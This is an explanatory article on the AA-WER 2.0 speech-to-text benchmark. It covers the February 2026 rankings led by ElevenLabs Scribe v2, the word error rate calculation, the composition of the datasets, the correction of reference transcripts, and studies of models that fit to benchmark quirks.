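# The AA-WER 2.0 speech-to-text benchmark and the first place of ElevenLabs Scribe v2

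## The February 2026 result and what it measures

AA-WER 2.0 is a benchmark that measures how accurately speech-to-text models transcribe spoken English. These models, also known by the older name automatic speech recognition (ASR), turn recordings or live speech into text for uses such as video captions and automated phone agents. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company that tests and ranks AI products, released version 2.0 on 18 February 2026. The score is an error rate, so lower is better. Scribe v2, from the voice-technology company ElevenLabs, came first with 2.3%, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.9% and Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral, at 3.0%.

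The date and the first five places in the table come from Artificial Analysis' announcement, *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). Press coverage followed around 1 March, and the scores further down the table come from The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. The Decoder gives a different fourth and fifth place, with Gemini 3 Flash at 3.1% and ElevenLabs' older Scribe v1 at 3.2%, but the table follows the announcement for both.

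| Model | Company | Position | AA-WER 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 1 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2 | 2.9% |
| Voxtral Small | Mistral | 3 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 4 | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 5 | 3.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 | OpenAI | middle | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 ASR Flash | Alibaba | near the bottom | 5.9% |
| Nova 2 Omni | Amazon | near the bottom | 6.0% |
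| Rev AI | Rev AI | last | 6.1% |

By late November 2026, six other models had overtaken Scribe v2 on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

### Word error rate

To score a model, a tester needs a recording and a reference transcript, which is a text that a person has checked against the recording. A program lines up the model's output with the reference and finds the smallest number of edits that would turn one into the other. It counts three kinds of edit: a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), an insertion (a word that nobody spoke) and a deletion (a spoken word that the model left out). Word error rate, or WER, is their sum divided by the length of the reference:

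WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words in the reference

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* gives an example in which the reference is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model transcribes it as "cat is on the big mat". The model has dropped the first "the", replaced "sat" with "is" and added "big". That makes three errors against six reference words, a word error rate of 50%.

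The company's leaderboard describes the score as the percentage of words transcribed incorrectly, which is only approximately right. Inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of words in the reference transcript, so the rate can exceed 100%. If a speaker says "yes" and the model writes "yes I do", two insertions over one reference word give 200%. Good models stay far below 100% on clear speech, but a model that adds a sentence nobody spoke during a silence can raise its average error rate considerably.

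Before the comparison, a program called a normaliser removes differences in spelling and format from both texts, so that "25" and "twenty five" match. Capital letters, punctuation and fillers such as "um" therefore do not affect the result. WER also does not depend on whether the model attached the words to the right speaker. Artificial Analysis measures speaker labelling, speed and price separately.

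AA-WER is a weighted average of a model's word error rates on several sets of recordings. Scribe v2's score of 2.3% means roughly 23 errors per thousand words, compared with 29 for Gemini 3 Pro, 30 for Voxtral Small and 61 for Rev AI. Scribe v2's error rate is 0.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, which amounts to about a fifth fewer errors. The gap between second and third place is about one error per thousand words.

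### Batch and streaming

The February ranking covers batch transcription, in which a model receives a whole file at once and can use the end of a sentence to interpret its beginning. A streaming model has to transcribe while the person is still speaking. Live captions and voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations with callers) need streaming.

ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2* presents Scribe v2 as a model for batch transcription, subtitles and captions, with particular strength on long and complex recordings. The company recommends another model, Scribe v2 Realtime, for agents. This makes Scribe v2 a slightly awkward winner of AA-WER 2.0, which takes half of its score from the kind of speech that people direct at voice agents.

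In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a streaming version of the benchmark that used the same roughly eight hours of audio. Scribe v2 Realtime had an error rate of 3.64% and returned its final transcript 0.14 seconds after the end of speech. Its error rate was the second lowest among the streaming models, but well above the 2.3% for Scribe v2 in February. A developer who picks ElevenLabs for a live phone agent because of the February table will be using a model that the table did not rank.

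### Transcription models and general models

Scribe v2 is a dedicated transcription model. ElevenLabs announced it on 9 January 2026 as the successor to its first speech-to-text model, according to Blockchain News' *ElevenLabs Launches Scribe v2* (2026). Customers can supply up to 100 names or technical terms for the model to recognize. The model can also mark the exact time of each word, label speakers and flag sensitive items such as payment details, but word error rate does not measure these outputs.

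ElevenLabs had already called Scribe v2 the most accurate model on standard benchmarks, with a chart from FLEURS, a public multilingual test. ElevenLabs' *Meet Scribe* had introduced the first version as the most accurate model in the world. Vendors choose which tests to include in their announcements, so first place in a test that someone else designed and ran is better evidence than either claim.

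Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, is a general reasoning model for complex tasks, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). The card calls it "natively multimodal", meaning that one model handles several kinds of input. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists those inputs as text, code, images, audio, video and PDF files, and the output as text only. To get a transcript, a user attaches a recording and asks for one in writing. The user could instead ask for a summary, or for a list of the decisions a meeting reached.

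The Decoder remarked that Google had not trained Gemini, which came second, specifically for transcription, and attributed the result to its general multimodal abilities. The rest of the ranking gives this some support. Gemini models took three of the first five places, so luck is a poor explanation, and they finished ahead of dedicated transcription products, including Qwen3 ASR Flash and Rev AI. But general multimodal ability is not enough for accurate transcription, since Amazon's Nova 2 Omni, another general multimodal model, came second from last.

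The two kinds are also more alike in design than the product names suggest. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a separate ranking, compared more than 60 models from 18 organisations in November 2025. The most accurate on English paired a Conformer encoder, a neural network that converts sound into a numerical representation, with a large language model that writes out the words. A language model has already learned a great deal about how sentences usually run, which helps it choose between words that sound alike.

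Voxtral Small is near the middle of this range. Mistral built it by joining a speech encoder to one of its language models, so it can transcribe recordings or answer questions about them. Mistral also published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so users can run it on their own machines, which they can't do with Scribe v2 or Gemini 3 Pro.

The companies whose general models did well in February kept building specialised ones. Google introduced a dedicated transcription model in August (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*), and Mistral described the design of its own dedicated family in December (*Voxtral Transcribe 3*).

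### Who runs the test

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, two former consultants, founded Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *The benchmark of AI* names the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Andrew Ng among the company's backers. According to the founders' podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant in 2023 and kept having to work out which model was good enough for each step. He found almost nobody independently comparing models on quality, speed and cost together. He and Cameron launched a website as a side project in January 2024, and two years later they had just over 20 staff.

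Artificial Analysis decided early on to run every test itself. Hill-Smith explained that AI companies prompt their models in different ways, and that these differences can decide the ranking when only a few points separate the competitors.

Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free and makes its money from two groups of customers. Businesses that use AI pay for reports, data and advice; *Access the world's leading insights on AI* advertises a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per seat. Companies that build AI pay for private tests of their own products. *Advisory & Custom Benchmarking Services* lists speech-to-text among its specialities, and Artificial Analysis also invites model developers to enquire about "private benchmarking and launch support".

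Artificial Analysis has a published policy on independence: "Providers cannot pay for results, methodology changes, or listing on the website." A developer could in principle give the testers a better model than its customers get. The founders said in the Latent Space interview that, to guard against this, the company also repeats tests through accounts that do not carry its name, which it calls its mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith said developers readily accept this because each wants to be sure that its rivals cannot cheat. The setting was friendly, since the interviewer, Shawn Wang (known as swyx), is on the company's list of backers.

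The policy forbids selling scores or places in the ranking, but a ranked company may still buy a private test from Artificial Analysis, which compiles the ranking. Many auditors and credit-rating agencies have a similar arrangement, and it is not evidence that anyone adjusted a speech-to-text result. It does mean that readers must partly trust Artificial Analysis, and more so since version 2.0, because half of the score now comes from recordings that outsiders cannot obtain.

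### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

Artificial Analysis published the first version of AA-WER in September 2025. It used about six hours of audio from three public datasets: AMI-SDM (meetings), VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches) and Earnings22 (company earnings calls). By February 2026 the company had found three faults in this material. Most public test sets date from before the spread of voice agents and contain no recordings of people talking to them. Developers may have trained their models on the public recordings. Some reference transcripts were also wrong, so models lost marks for correct transcriptions.

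Hill-Smith had described a more general form of the second worry a month earlier, telling Latent Space that "the things that get measured become things that get targeted". Even without cheating, researchers who know which test everyone watches will work on whatever raises the score, and part of the gain may not carry over to other recordings. Hill-Smith's remedy was to keep building new tests.

Artificial Analysis made five changes in version 2.0:

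- It added AA-AgentTalk, about 250 minutes of speech for voice agents and similar uses, as a held-out test set, meaning one that it keeps unpublished.
- It corrected the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22 by hand and released the corrected texts.
- It dropped AMI-SDM, whose transcripts had too many errors to repair without a long series of judgement calls.
- It extended the normaliser that OpenAI wrote for its Whisper model, so that fewer differences of format count as errors.
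- It gave AA-AgentTalk half of the weight in the final score and the other two datasets a quarter each.

The last change directly affects the headline figure. Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on AA-AgentTalk, 1.8% on VoxPopuli and 4.1% on Earnings22. AA-AgentTalk counts for half of the overall score and the other two for a quarter each, which gives 2.275%, published as 2.3%. With equal weights, the same transcripts would have scored 2.5%, so the weighting favours the kind of speech on which Scribe v2 did best. Scribe v2 had the lowest error rate on AA-AgentTalk and Earnings22, while Gemini 3 Pro was ahead on VoxPopuli by 0.1 percentage points.

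Scores from versions 1.0 and 2.0 are not meaningfully comparable, because version 2.0 uses new recordings, corrected references, a different normaliser and different weights. A model's score could change considerably between the two even if the model stayed the same. Scores can also shift slightly within version 2, because Artificial Analysis revised the normaliser in April 2026 (version 2.1) and again in May (version 2.2), both times to count more harmless variants as equal. Scribe v2 scored 2.2% on the November leaderboard, 0.1 percentage points lower than in February, and the normaliser revisions could account for all of that improvement.

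## Choosing the recordings

The recordings chosen can change an error rate more than the model chosen. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard gets around 2% of words wrong in read speech and between 5% and 12% in spontaneous speech. By comparison, only 3.8 percentage points separated the first model from the last in the February AA-WER 2.0 ranking. Slang, strong emotion, background noise, overlapping talk and a distant microphone also raise error rates, as do accents and age groups that are rare in a model's training data.

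The choice of recordings can also change the order of the models. In the March 2026 results of Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, Scribe v2 ranked seventh on short English recordings and first on long ones. The leaderboard and AA-WER 2.0 also use different reference transcripts and normalisers, so the recordings may explain only part of the difference in rank.

### The three datasets

Artificial Analysis uses about eight hours of audio, from three datasets:

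| Dataset | Kind of speech | Recordings | Length of each | Total | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Scripted prompts, mainly for voice agents | 469 | 8–109 seconds | about 250 minutes | Unpublished |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 628 | 5–38 seconds | about 119 minutes | Public |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 6 | about 14–22 minutes | about 115 minutes | Public |

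Wang, Rivière and colleagues at Facebook AI (2021) built VoxPopuli from recordings of European Parliament events from 2009 to 2020. For plenary sessions, they also downloaded the official transcripts, matched them to the audio with a speech recognition system, and cut the audio into short clips. They discarded any clip whose official text differed from the system's output by more than 20% of characters.

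This filter was meant to catch faulty transcripts, but it would also discard a clip with a perfect transcript if the system could not recognise the speech. The remaining clips therefore probably over-represent speech that software could already transcribe well around 2021. They also come from a single setting, in which people take turns giving formal speeches. The transcribed English part has 1,313 speakers, about 30% of them women.

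Wang and colleagues split the clips into a large training set and two small sets for development and testing, with no speaker in more than one set. Developers are allowed to train on the training set. A model trained on it is tested on new voices, but it has already learned the Parliament's acoustics, vocabulary and transcript style.

Earnings22 is a set of 125 conference calls, 119 hours in all, in which companies from 27 countries discuss their results. Del Rio, Ha and colleagues built it as a test of accented English from real situations (*Earnings-22*, 2022). They picked five calls per country at random, for as many countries as they could. Rating each speaker's accent takes language experts, so they instead labelled each call with the country of the company's headquarters, which means a British finance director at a Japanese firm would count as an Asian speaker.

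Del Rio and colleagues worked at Rev.com, which sells speech recognition, and the company's transcribers wrote the reference transcripts. This could have favoured Rev's models, but Rev AI still came last in AA-WER 2.0.

Artificial Analysis uses only six recordings from this collection. They last 14 to 22 minutes, while the average call in the collection lasts 57, so they are either excerpts or unusually short calls. They cover at most six of the 27 countries. Earnings22 makes up a quarter of the final score, so each recording determines about 4% of it, roughly 40 times as much as an average AA-AgentTalk clip. Del Rio and colleagues found significantly higher error rates for some regions than for others, so a different six recordings could have made the test easier or harder.

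A benchmark could use a larger sample, such as *Earnings25* (2026), which contains 498 hours of audio from about 500 full calls by companies in the S&P 500 share index. It also has a smaller set of 290 segments, one for each industry, taken only from US companies so that a tester can hold accent roughly constant. The drawback is that transcripts of 498 hours are much harder for a small team to correct by hand than transcripts of 115 minutes.

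### What AA-AgentTalk contains

Artificial Analysis divided the prompts for AA-AgentTalk into six categories:

| Category | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Voice agents and call centres | 40% | Customer support, escalated complaints, bookings |
| Instructions to AI agents | 20% | Requests to coding, research and writing agents |
| Industry jargon | 15% | Finance, healthcare, insurance, law, engineering |
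| Meetings | 10% | Sales, technical and corporate meetings |
| Consumer and personal | 10% | Shopping, smart homes, personal assistants |
| Media | 5% | Podcasts, documentaries, news, sports commentary |

The company recruited people to read the prompts aloud on their own devices, in their usual surroundings. Each person recorded several prompts in different categories and speaking styles. The set covers 17 accent groups and eight styles. In 75% of the recordings, the speakers use their natural voice. In the others, they speak quickly, slowly, quietly or loudly, sound tired, vary their volume, or are slightly out of breath. About 70% of the recordings come from quiet indoor places, and 30% have background noise.

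This variety keeps one accent or one noisy room from dominating the score, but it also leaves few clips for each accent or style. On average, an accent group has about 28 clips, or 15 minutes of speech, and a style other than the natural voice has about 17 clips. These samples are too small to use for choosing a model for callers with a particular accent.

The recording devices are more typical of office software use than of call centres. Built-in laptop microphones account for 47% of the total and built-in phone microphones for 18%. Headsets, earphones and USB microphones make up most of the rest. People usually call support lines by phone, and even a recording made on a phone differs from a phone call, because a traditional telephone line removes the higher frequencies of a voice.

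Participants first corrected their own transcripts wherever they had departed from the prompt. The company then reviewed about 1,300 recordings to make sure that the transcripts matched the audio, and kept 469 (36%). Finally, its staff checked each transcript again. This procedure should give a reliable reference, but it may also have removed difficult speech, because the easiest way to deal with a mumbled clip that a reviewer can't make out is to drop it.

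Harrington and colleagues judged 69 passages in recordings of ordinary conversation unintelligible and left them out of their analysis. The speech-to-text model had nevertheless produced text for 57 of them. A customer would receive those guesses in the transcript, but a tester cannot mark them right or wrong without knowing what the speaker said.

### Scripted prompts and real conversation

Scripts let the tester choose what the recordings contain. If 40% of the test should concern call centres, the tester writes 40% of the prompts about them. Rare but important material, such as policy numbers and drug names, can appear as often as the tester likes. Appen (2026), a company that supplies speech data, writes its scripts to contain chosen proportions of speech sounds, names, numbers and specialist terms. A script also provides a first draft of the reference transcript, and the tester doesn't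 need to use real customers' private details.

Real callers hesitate, start again and talk over the agent. A script can imitate some of this. One sample prompt from Artificial Analysis tests whether a model can follow a correction by having a customer give an account number as "A A C, excuse me, A C C" before continuing with the digits. But a person reading the line knows what is coming and will probably pronounce every letter clearly, while a real caller searching for the number on an old bill may not.

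*Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (Wormald and Harrington, 2026) gives an idea of what recordings of people reading aloud leave out. Wormald and Harrington took a five-minute sample of each of 13 speakers from conversations between young men in Bradford and Leicester. The recording conditions were good, with a quiet room and a microphone worn at the neck. They transcribed the samples with CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper designed to preserve hesitations. The average error rate was 9.88%, but individual speakers' rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%.

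The model correctly transcribed 93% of hesitation sounds, 73% to 78% of phrases that speakers repeated or abandoned, and 30% to 56% of repeated and broken-off words. If a benchmark's normaliser deletes "um" anyway, leaving it out of the scripts matters little, but leaving out broken-off words matters more.

Speed alone explained little of the difference in error rates. The man with the lowest error rate spoke almost as fast as the man with the highest, at 5.7 syllables a second against 6.0, but he pronounced his sounds distinctly, while the other man slurred or dropped many of them and often interrupted himself in the middle of a word. Asking a participant to read quickly, as Artificial Analysis did, reproduces the speed but not necessarily the slurring. Thirteen men and one open model are a narrow basis for exact figures, and the models at the top of AA-WER 2.0 may cope better. Still, any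 model could probably recover sounds that the speaker left out only by guessing from context.

Role-play offers a compromise. In *Announcing the AMI Meeting Corpus*, Carletta (2006) describes a collection in which about a third of the meetings would have taken place anyway. In the rest, participants played members of an invented design team and took a product from first meeting to completion in a day, choosing their own words. Carletta argued that role-played meetings are easier to interpret because researchers control what each person knows and wants. The collection included the natural meetings as a safeguard. A tester of voice agents could similarly ask participants to move an appointment or dispute a bill in their own words.

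AA-AgentTalk has no such unscripted part. Scribe v2's error rate of 1.6% on it is close to the 2% that Harrington and colleagues give for read speech, and a company that deploys the model on live calls should expect more errors. Live calls would also change the order of the models if some handle broken-off speech much better than others, but recordings of people reading aloud can't show whether they do.

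### The removal of meeting recordings

Version 1.0 of the benchmark included unscripted conversation, in the AMI-SDM dataset. The AMI collection has 100 hours of meetings in English. Carletta notes that most of the participants were not native speakers and that the meetings took place in three rooms with different acoustics. SDM stands for "single distant microphone", which *Making the Most from Multiple Microphones in Meeting Recognition* defines as the condition where the recogniser receives sound from only one centrally placed microphone.

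This makes transcription much harder than with a headset. Renals and Swietojanski's *Distant Speech Recognition Experiments using the AMI Corpus* lists people talking at the same time, echoing rooms and a very conversational style among the difficulties.

Artificial Analysis had good reason to drop AMI-SDM over its transcript errors, but those errors are probably connected to the difficulty of the speech. When two people talk at once at the far end of a room, human transcribers also struggle to tell what each said. Keeping only recordings whose transcripts are certain therefore tends to remove the speech on which models fail most often. The filter that Wang and colleagues applied to VoxPopuli probably had a similar effect, and the selection of clips for AA-AgentTalk may have too.

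Version 2.0 still has some conversation in the Earnings22 recordings, which include overlapping speakers, according to Artificial Analysis. For the "meetings" category of AA-AgentTalk, participants also read prompts aloud rather than hold a conversation. Artificial Analysis later assembled a separate set of 97 conversations, totaling about 6.8 hours, with two to eight people in each. About two hours come from NOTSOFAR-1, a public collection of meetings recorded on one shared microphone. The 97-conversation set tests whether a model assigns words to the right speaker, and its results do not count toward AA-WER.

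Anyone who needs transcripts from a conference room will have to consult other benchmarks besides AA-WER. In June 2026 Treble Technologies (2026), which sells acoustic simulation, launched the Far Field ASR Leaderboard with Hugging Face. It measures accuracy in simulated rooms with echo, background noise and competing speech. Simulation avoids part of the problem with AMI, since a tester can start with clean speech whose text is known and then add the echo.

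### Public and held-out recordings

Anyone can repeat a test that uses a public test set and check it for mistakes, but developers can also train their models on the answers. Hugging Face acknowledges that it cannot fully guarantee that no model on its leaderboard was trained this way. One safeguard is that it uses several datasets, so an unusually good score on one of them stands out. Each ranking also includes at least one dataset whose licence excludes commercial use, which should discourage companies from training their products on it.

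Held-out data gives stronger protection, since developers can't train on AA-AgentTalk's clips and reference transcripts if they have never had them. Memorised public recordings are a poor explanation for Scribe v2's first place in February, because its lead was largest on this unpublished set. Its error rate there was 0.7 points lower than that of the next-best model, AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, which Artificial Analysis lists at 2.3%. Scribe v2 led the runner-up by 0.3 points on Earnings22 and did not lead on VoxPopuli.

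The protection covers only half of the score, however. The other half uses public audio, and Artificial Analysis has also made its corrected transcripts public. Other researchers can check and reuse them, but developers can also train on the text used to score their models. Any resulting gains are hard to distinguish from real improvement. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, 2026) examines how to measure such gains.

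Even the private audio is not entirely private, because Artificial Analysis tests models through their endpoints and has to send the AA-AgentTalk clips to the companies it ranks. It does not send the reference text. To exploit the clips, a company would have to recognise them among its customers' recordings, store them and have someone transcribe them. Testing through accounts that don't carry Artificial Analysis' name makes the clips harder to recognise. The risk still grows over time, since Artificial Analysis sends the same 469 clips whenever it tests a new model.

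A developer can also prepare for the test without seeing any of its clips. Artificial Analysis has published the categories and their shares, the speaking styles, the devices and several sample prompts, which is enough to commission similar recordings and train a model on them. If the developer's customers build voice agents, this training might be sensible product development and might improve the model for them too. The score would then overstate the model's accuracy only on other kinds of speech.

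### The private sets of the Open ASR Leaderboard

Hugging Face faced the same choice three months after AA-WER 2.0 appeared. Its leaderboard dates from September 2023 and had drawn more than 710,000 visits, which made its public test sets an attractive target for "benchmaxxing," slang for raising a benchmark score without a matching improvement in real use. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced 11 private test sets in May.

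Appen supplied seven of the splits and DataoceanAI four, for a total of almost 30 hours. The accents are American, British, Australian, Canadian and Indian. Six splits contain scripted speech, and the other five contain spontaneous conversation, which makes up about two thirds of the total time. The private sets therefore have the natural speech that AA-AgentTalk lacks, although they focus less on requests to voice agents.

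Hugging Face publishes an overall average and separate averages for scripted, conversational, American and non-American speech, but not a score for each split. If developers could see their result on, say, Appen's Indian conversations, they could buy similar recordings and see their error rate on that split fall. With only the averages, they can't tell which supplier's data helped, but readers can still see whether a model is weak on conversation.

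Wei Chu, a researcher with an Olewave address, pointed out in a comment under the announcement that both suppliers also sell training data to speech-to-text companies. A model trained on an Appen product may score better on Appen's test, even if the product and the test share no recordings. Chu urged caution about mixing the private sets into the rankings, and added that many good open datasets go unnoticed because their creators have no sales teams.

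Hugging Face agreed with the call for caution. It had asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to their clients, but it admitted that similar data could still help a model. To limit this, it used more than one supplier, gave each equal weight in the private average, and left the private sets out of the default ranking, though readers can switch them on. Anyone can propose adding a neglected open dataset through the project's public code page.

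Equal weights limit what a developer can gain from one supplier, but they don't stop a developer from buying from both. Leaving the private sets out of the default average protects the headline ranking from the suppliers' influence, but the ranking then rests entirely on public data. Artificial Analysis accepted the opposite risk when it based half of its headline score on a private set. Because it recruited the readers itself, it does not depend on a company that sells similar recordings for training.

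The private sets change the order of the models. Appen reports that when they were included, Zoom's Scribe v1, which is unrelated to the ElevenLabs model, rose from fourth place to first, and the public leader dropped one place. Appen takes such shifts as a sign that some public scores overstate how well a model handles new material. That may be true, but the private sets also contain a different mix of accents and more conversation than many public ones, so a model could move up because it is good at those. The change in rank doesn't show which explanation is right. Appen also sells private recordings, so it has an interest in showing that they are necessary.

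The leaderboard has continued to add public datasets alongside the private ones. It added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November 2026 and Voice Code Bench, a set of 300 workplace recordings, in December. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes the set as a test of exact values such as email addresses and file paths. A new public set is most informative in its first months, before developers have had time to train on it.

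### A procedure for choosing recordings

A company testing models for its own use can avoid several of these compromises because it knows what its recordings will sound like.

1. Listen to a random sample of the recordings that the model will have to transcribe. Note the devices, noise, accents, number of speakers and typical length, and use their proportions as targets for the test.
2. Use real recordings where the law and the speakers' consent allow it. Where they don't, give participants a role and a task and let them choose their own words. Keep scripts for material that rarely comes up but has to be right, such as account numbers.
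3. Record through the same channel as in actual use. For a phone service, that means a phone call.
4. Prefer short extracts from many speakers to long recordings of a few. Six calls can leave the result dependent on six companies.
5. Decide which recordings to exclude before running any model, and count what you remove. Put unintelligible passages in a separate group, then check whether each model leaves them blank or invents words.
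6. Keep difficult conditions, such as distant microphones and overlapping talk, in groups of their own. A model's failure on them can otherwise disappear in a good average.
7. Set aside part of the material for trying out settings and use the rest only for the final comparison. No speaker should appear in both parts.
8. Do not publish the test recordings or their transcripts. Before sending audio to an endpoint, read the provider's terms on storing customers' data and training on it. Run open models on your own machines, so that the audio never leaves them.
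9. Add new recordings before each later round of tests, and score the old and new ones separately. If a model improves only on the old ones, suspect that it has learned the test.

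## Correcting the reference transcripts

Word error rate counts every difference between a model's output and the reference transcript as an error by the model. If the reference is wrong, an accurate transcript scores worse than one that contains the same mistake as the reference. Artificial Analysis therefore corrected the reference transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings22 for version 2.0.

### Two errors in a perfect transcript

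In one VoxPopuli clip, a speaker in the European Parliament says "Thank you, Mr President" and goes on to complain that a procedure is not secret. The original reference leaves out "Thank you". Restoring those two words reverses the scores of an accurate model and an inaccurate one:

| Model's output | Original reference (16 words) | Corrected reference (18 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Every word in the recording | 2 insertions, 12.5% | No errors |
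| The same without "Thank you" | No errors | 2 deletions, 11.1% |

Artificial Analysis also changed "it is" to "it's" in this clip. That doesn't affect the count if the normaliser treats the two as equal, as normalisers of this type usually do.

The editors of the Parliament's official transcripts probably leave out such courtesies because they write for readers. "Thank you" makes up only about a tenth of this clip's characters, so Wang and colleagues' 20% filter could not catch the omission.

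In another clip, small errors in the original reference would give a perfect transcript a word error rate of 17%. The reference has "the AFET opinion" (AFET is the Parliament's foreign affairs committee) where the speaker said "the opinion of AFET", and it ends with "third counties" instead of "third countries". The first phrase accounts for three word errors and the last word for one, which makes four errors in 23 words.

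### The correction rules

Artificial Analysis aimed for a verbatim reference, which records the words as the speaker said them. Its reviewers followed four main rules:

| Case | Rule | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word, misspelling or wrong contraction | Write what the speaker said | Little, if the recording is clear |
| Repeated word, such as "the the" | Keep it, or add it if the reference lacks it | A choice of convention |
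| Word fragment, such as "evac-" before "evacuate" | Remove it | A choice of convention |
| Speaker's mistake in grammar or tense | Keep it if the choice of word is clear | A choice of convention, and often a decision about what the speaker said |

The reviewers left alone whatever the normaliser already evens out.

The corrected transcripts keep repeated words but leave out fragments. If a speaker says "the the", a model that writes a single "the" gets a deletion, while a model that writes the fragment in "evac- evacuate" gets an insertion. Artificial Analysis says it removes fragments because there is no clear way to write them, which is a sensible reason. But together the two rules favour a model that keeps whole repeated words and drops partial ones, and another tester could reasonably have chosen different rules.

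The grammar rule is the hardest to apply, particularly to speakers with an accent. A faint final consonant may be all that distinguishes "depends" from "depend", and a reviewer who has just read one version is likely to hear that version. A model that has learned usual English sentence patterns may correct the speaker's grammar, and if the reviewer keeps the mistake in the reference, the correction counts as a substitution error.

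Artificial Analysis calls the corrected transcripts its best effort, labels them version 1.0 and invites people to report remaining errors.

### How the correction changed the scores

Artificial Analysis scored the same models against the old and the new references. The average word error rate fell on both datasets:

| Dataset | Average fall | Largest falls | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
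| VoxPopuli | 3.5 points | Rev AI (5.4), Deepgram's Nova-3 (5.2), Whisper Large v3 (5.1) | Google's Chirp 2 (up 1.4) |
| Earnings22 | 5.6 points | Qwen3 ASR Flash (7.7), NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 (7.4), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.9) | None |

These are large changes for a test on which the best models make two or three errors per hundred words. After weighting, the average drops in error rate come to about 2.3 points of AA-WER, as much as Scribe v2's entire score in February. With the old references, much of the error the benchmark attributed to models would have come from mistakes in the transcripts.

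The correction also affected the models unequally. On VoxPopuli, Rev AI's score improved by 5.4 points and Chirp 2's worsened by 1.4, although neither model's output had changed. This 6.8-point difference is larger than the gap between first and last place in the February ranking.

Correcting a word in the reference removes an error from a model that had transcribed it properly and adds one to a model that had matched the old text. Chirp 2's error rate rose, so it must have matched the old text more often than the new one where the two differ. It may tidy up speech in the same way as the Parliament's editors. However, a general habit of tidying should also have raised its error rate on Earnings22, where reviewers applied the same rules, but no model got worse there. That argument is fairly weak, since the errors in Earnings22 may have been of a different kind. Alternatively, Chirp 2 may have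 learned the peculiarities of VoxPopuli's references.

Changing references doesn't always lower error rates. Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, worked on a language with few recordings and no standard spelling. They replaced the different spellings of each word in the references with a single form, thinking the inconsistencies might explain the high error rates. A model trained and tested on the uniform text got 36.2% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 31.6% on the original text. The researchers suspected that poor audio was the larger problem. Their results don't conflict with those of Artificial Analysis, which checked words against the recording rather than standardising spellings. But a tester should measure how a correction changes the error rate before attributing errors to the references.

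### Models that reproduce the reference's mistakes

A wrong reference can show whether a model is transcribing the recording or has learned what the benchmark expects. In August 2026, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues used this idea in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* to test 11 open models for benchmark fitting, a gain in score that comes from learning a test's peculiarities. Most of the researchers work at Hume AI, a voice-technology company. They ran three kinds of test, which they call probes, on VoxPopuli and on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings.

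The VoxPopuli probe looked for reference errors that models repeat. To avoid listening to every clip, the researchers used a panel of four models, chosen because their output closely matched the sounds in the recordings. They counted a probable reference error wherever all four models disagreed with the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 of these in 745 clips: 586 substitutions, 441 deletions and 86 insertions. These affected 40% of all clips and about 3% of the words. The researchers also compared a sample with Artificial Analysis's corrections, which included 93% of the panel's findings in that sample.

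They then counted how often each model gave the wrong reference text instead of the words in the recording. They scored each panel member using errors on which the other three agreed.

| Model | Maker | Errors found by the panel | Errors corrected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Cohere | 30% | 52% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | NVIDIA | 23% | 41% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | IBM | 21% | 42% |
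| Higgs Audio v3 8B | Boson AI | 21% | 39% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Microsoft | 19% | 38% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | NVIDIA | 18% | 38% |
| Qwen3 ASR 0.6B | Alibaba | 9% | 19% |
| Moonshine Streaming | Moonshine AI | 6% | 14% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | Mistral | 4% | 9% |
| Kimi Audio 7B | Moonshot AI | 3% | 7% |
| Whisper Large v3 | OpenAI | 2% | 8% |

The six models at the top of the table, which reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors the panel found, also had the six best published scores on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. The other five all scored 6.5% or worse. The panel probably did not cause this division. Its four members are all in the lower group, but so is Whisper, which was not on the panel, and the human corrections produce almost the same order.

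About 3% of the reference words are wrong, and a model that repeats one of them is scored as correct. By a rough estimate, this lowers Cohere Transcribe's word error rate by 0.8 percentage points and Parakeet's by 0.5, compared with Whisper. The gap between the two groups of models is at least 0.7 points, so repeating the reference's mistakes could account for much of the gap.

The models split the same way on the clip with the missing "Thank you". All six fitted models left the words out, and the other five included them. Lebryk writes in a blog post about the study that the models that left them out also tended to write "Mr" without a full stop, as VoxPopuli does, while the others usually wrote "Mr."

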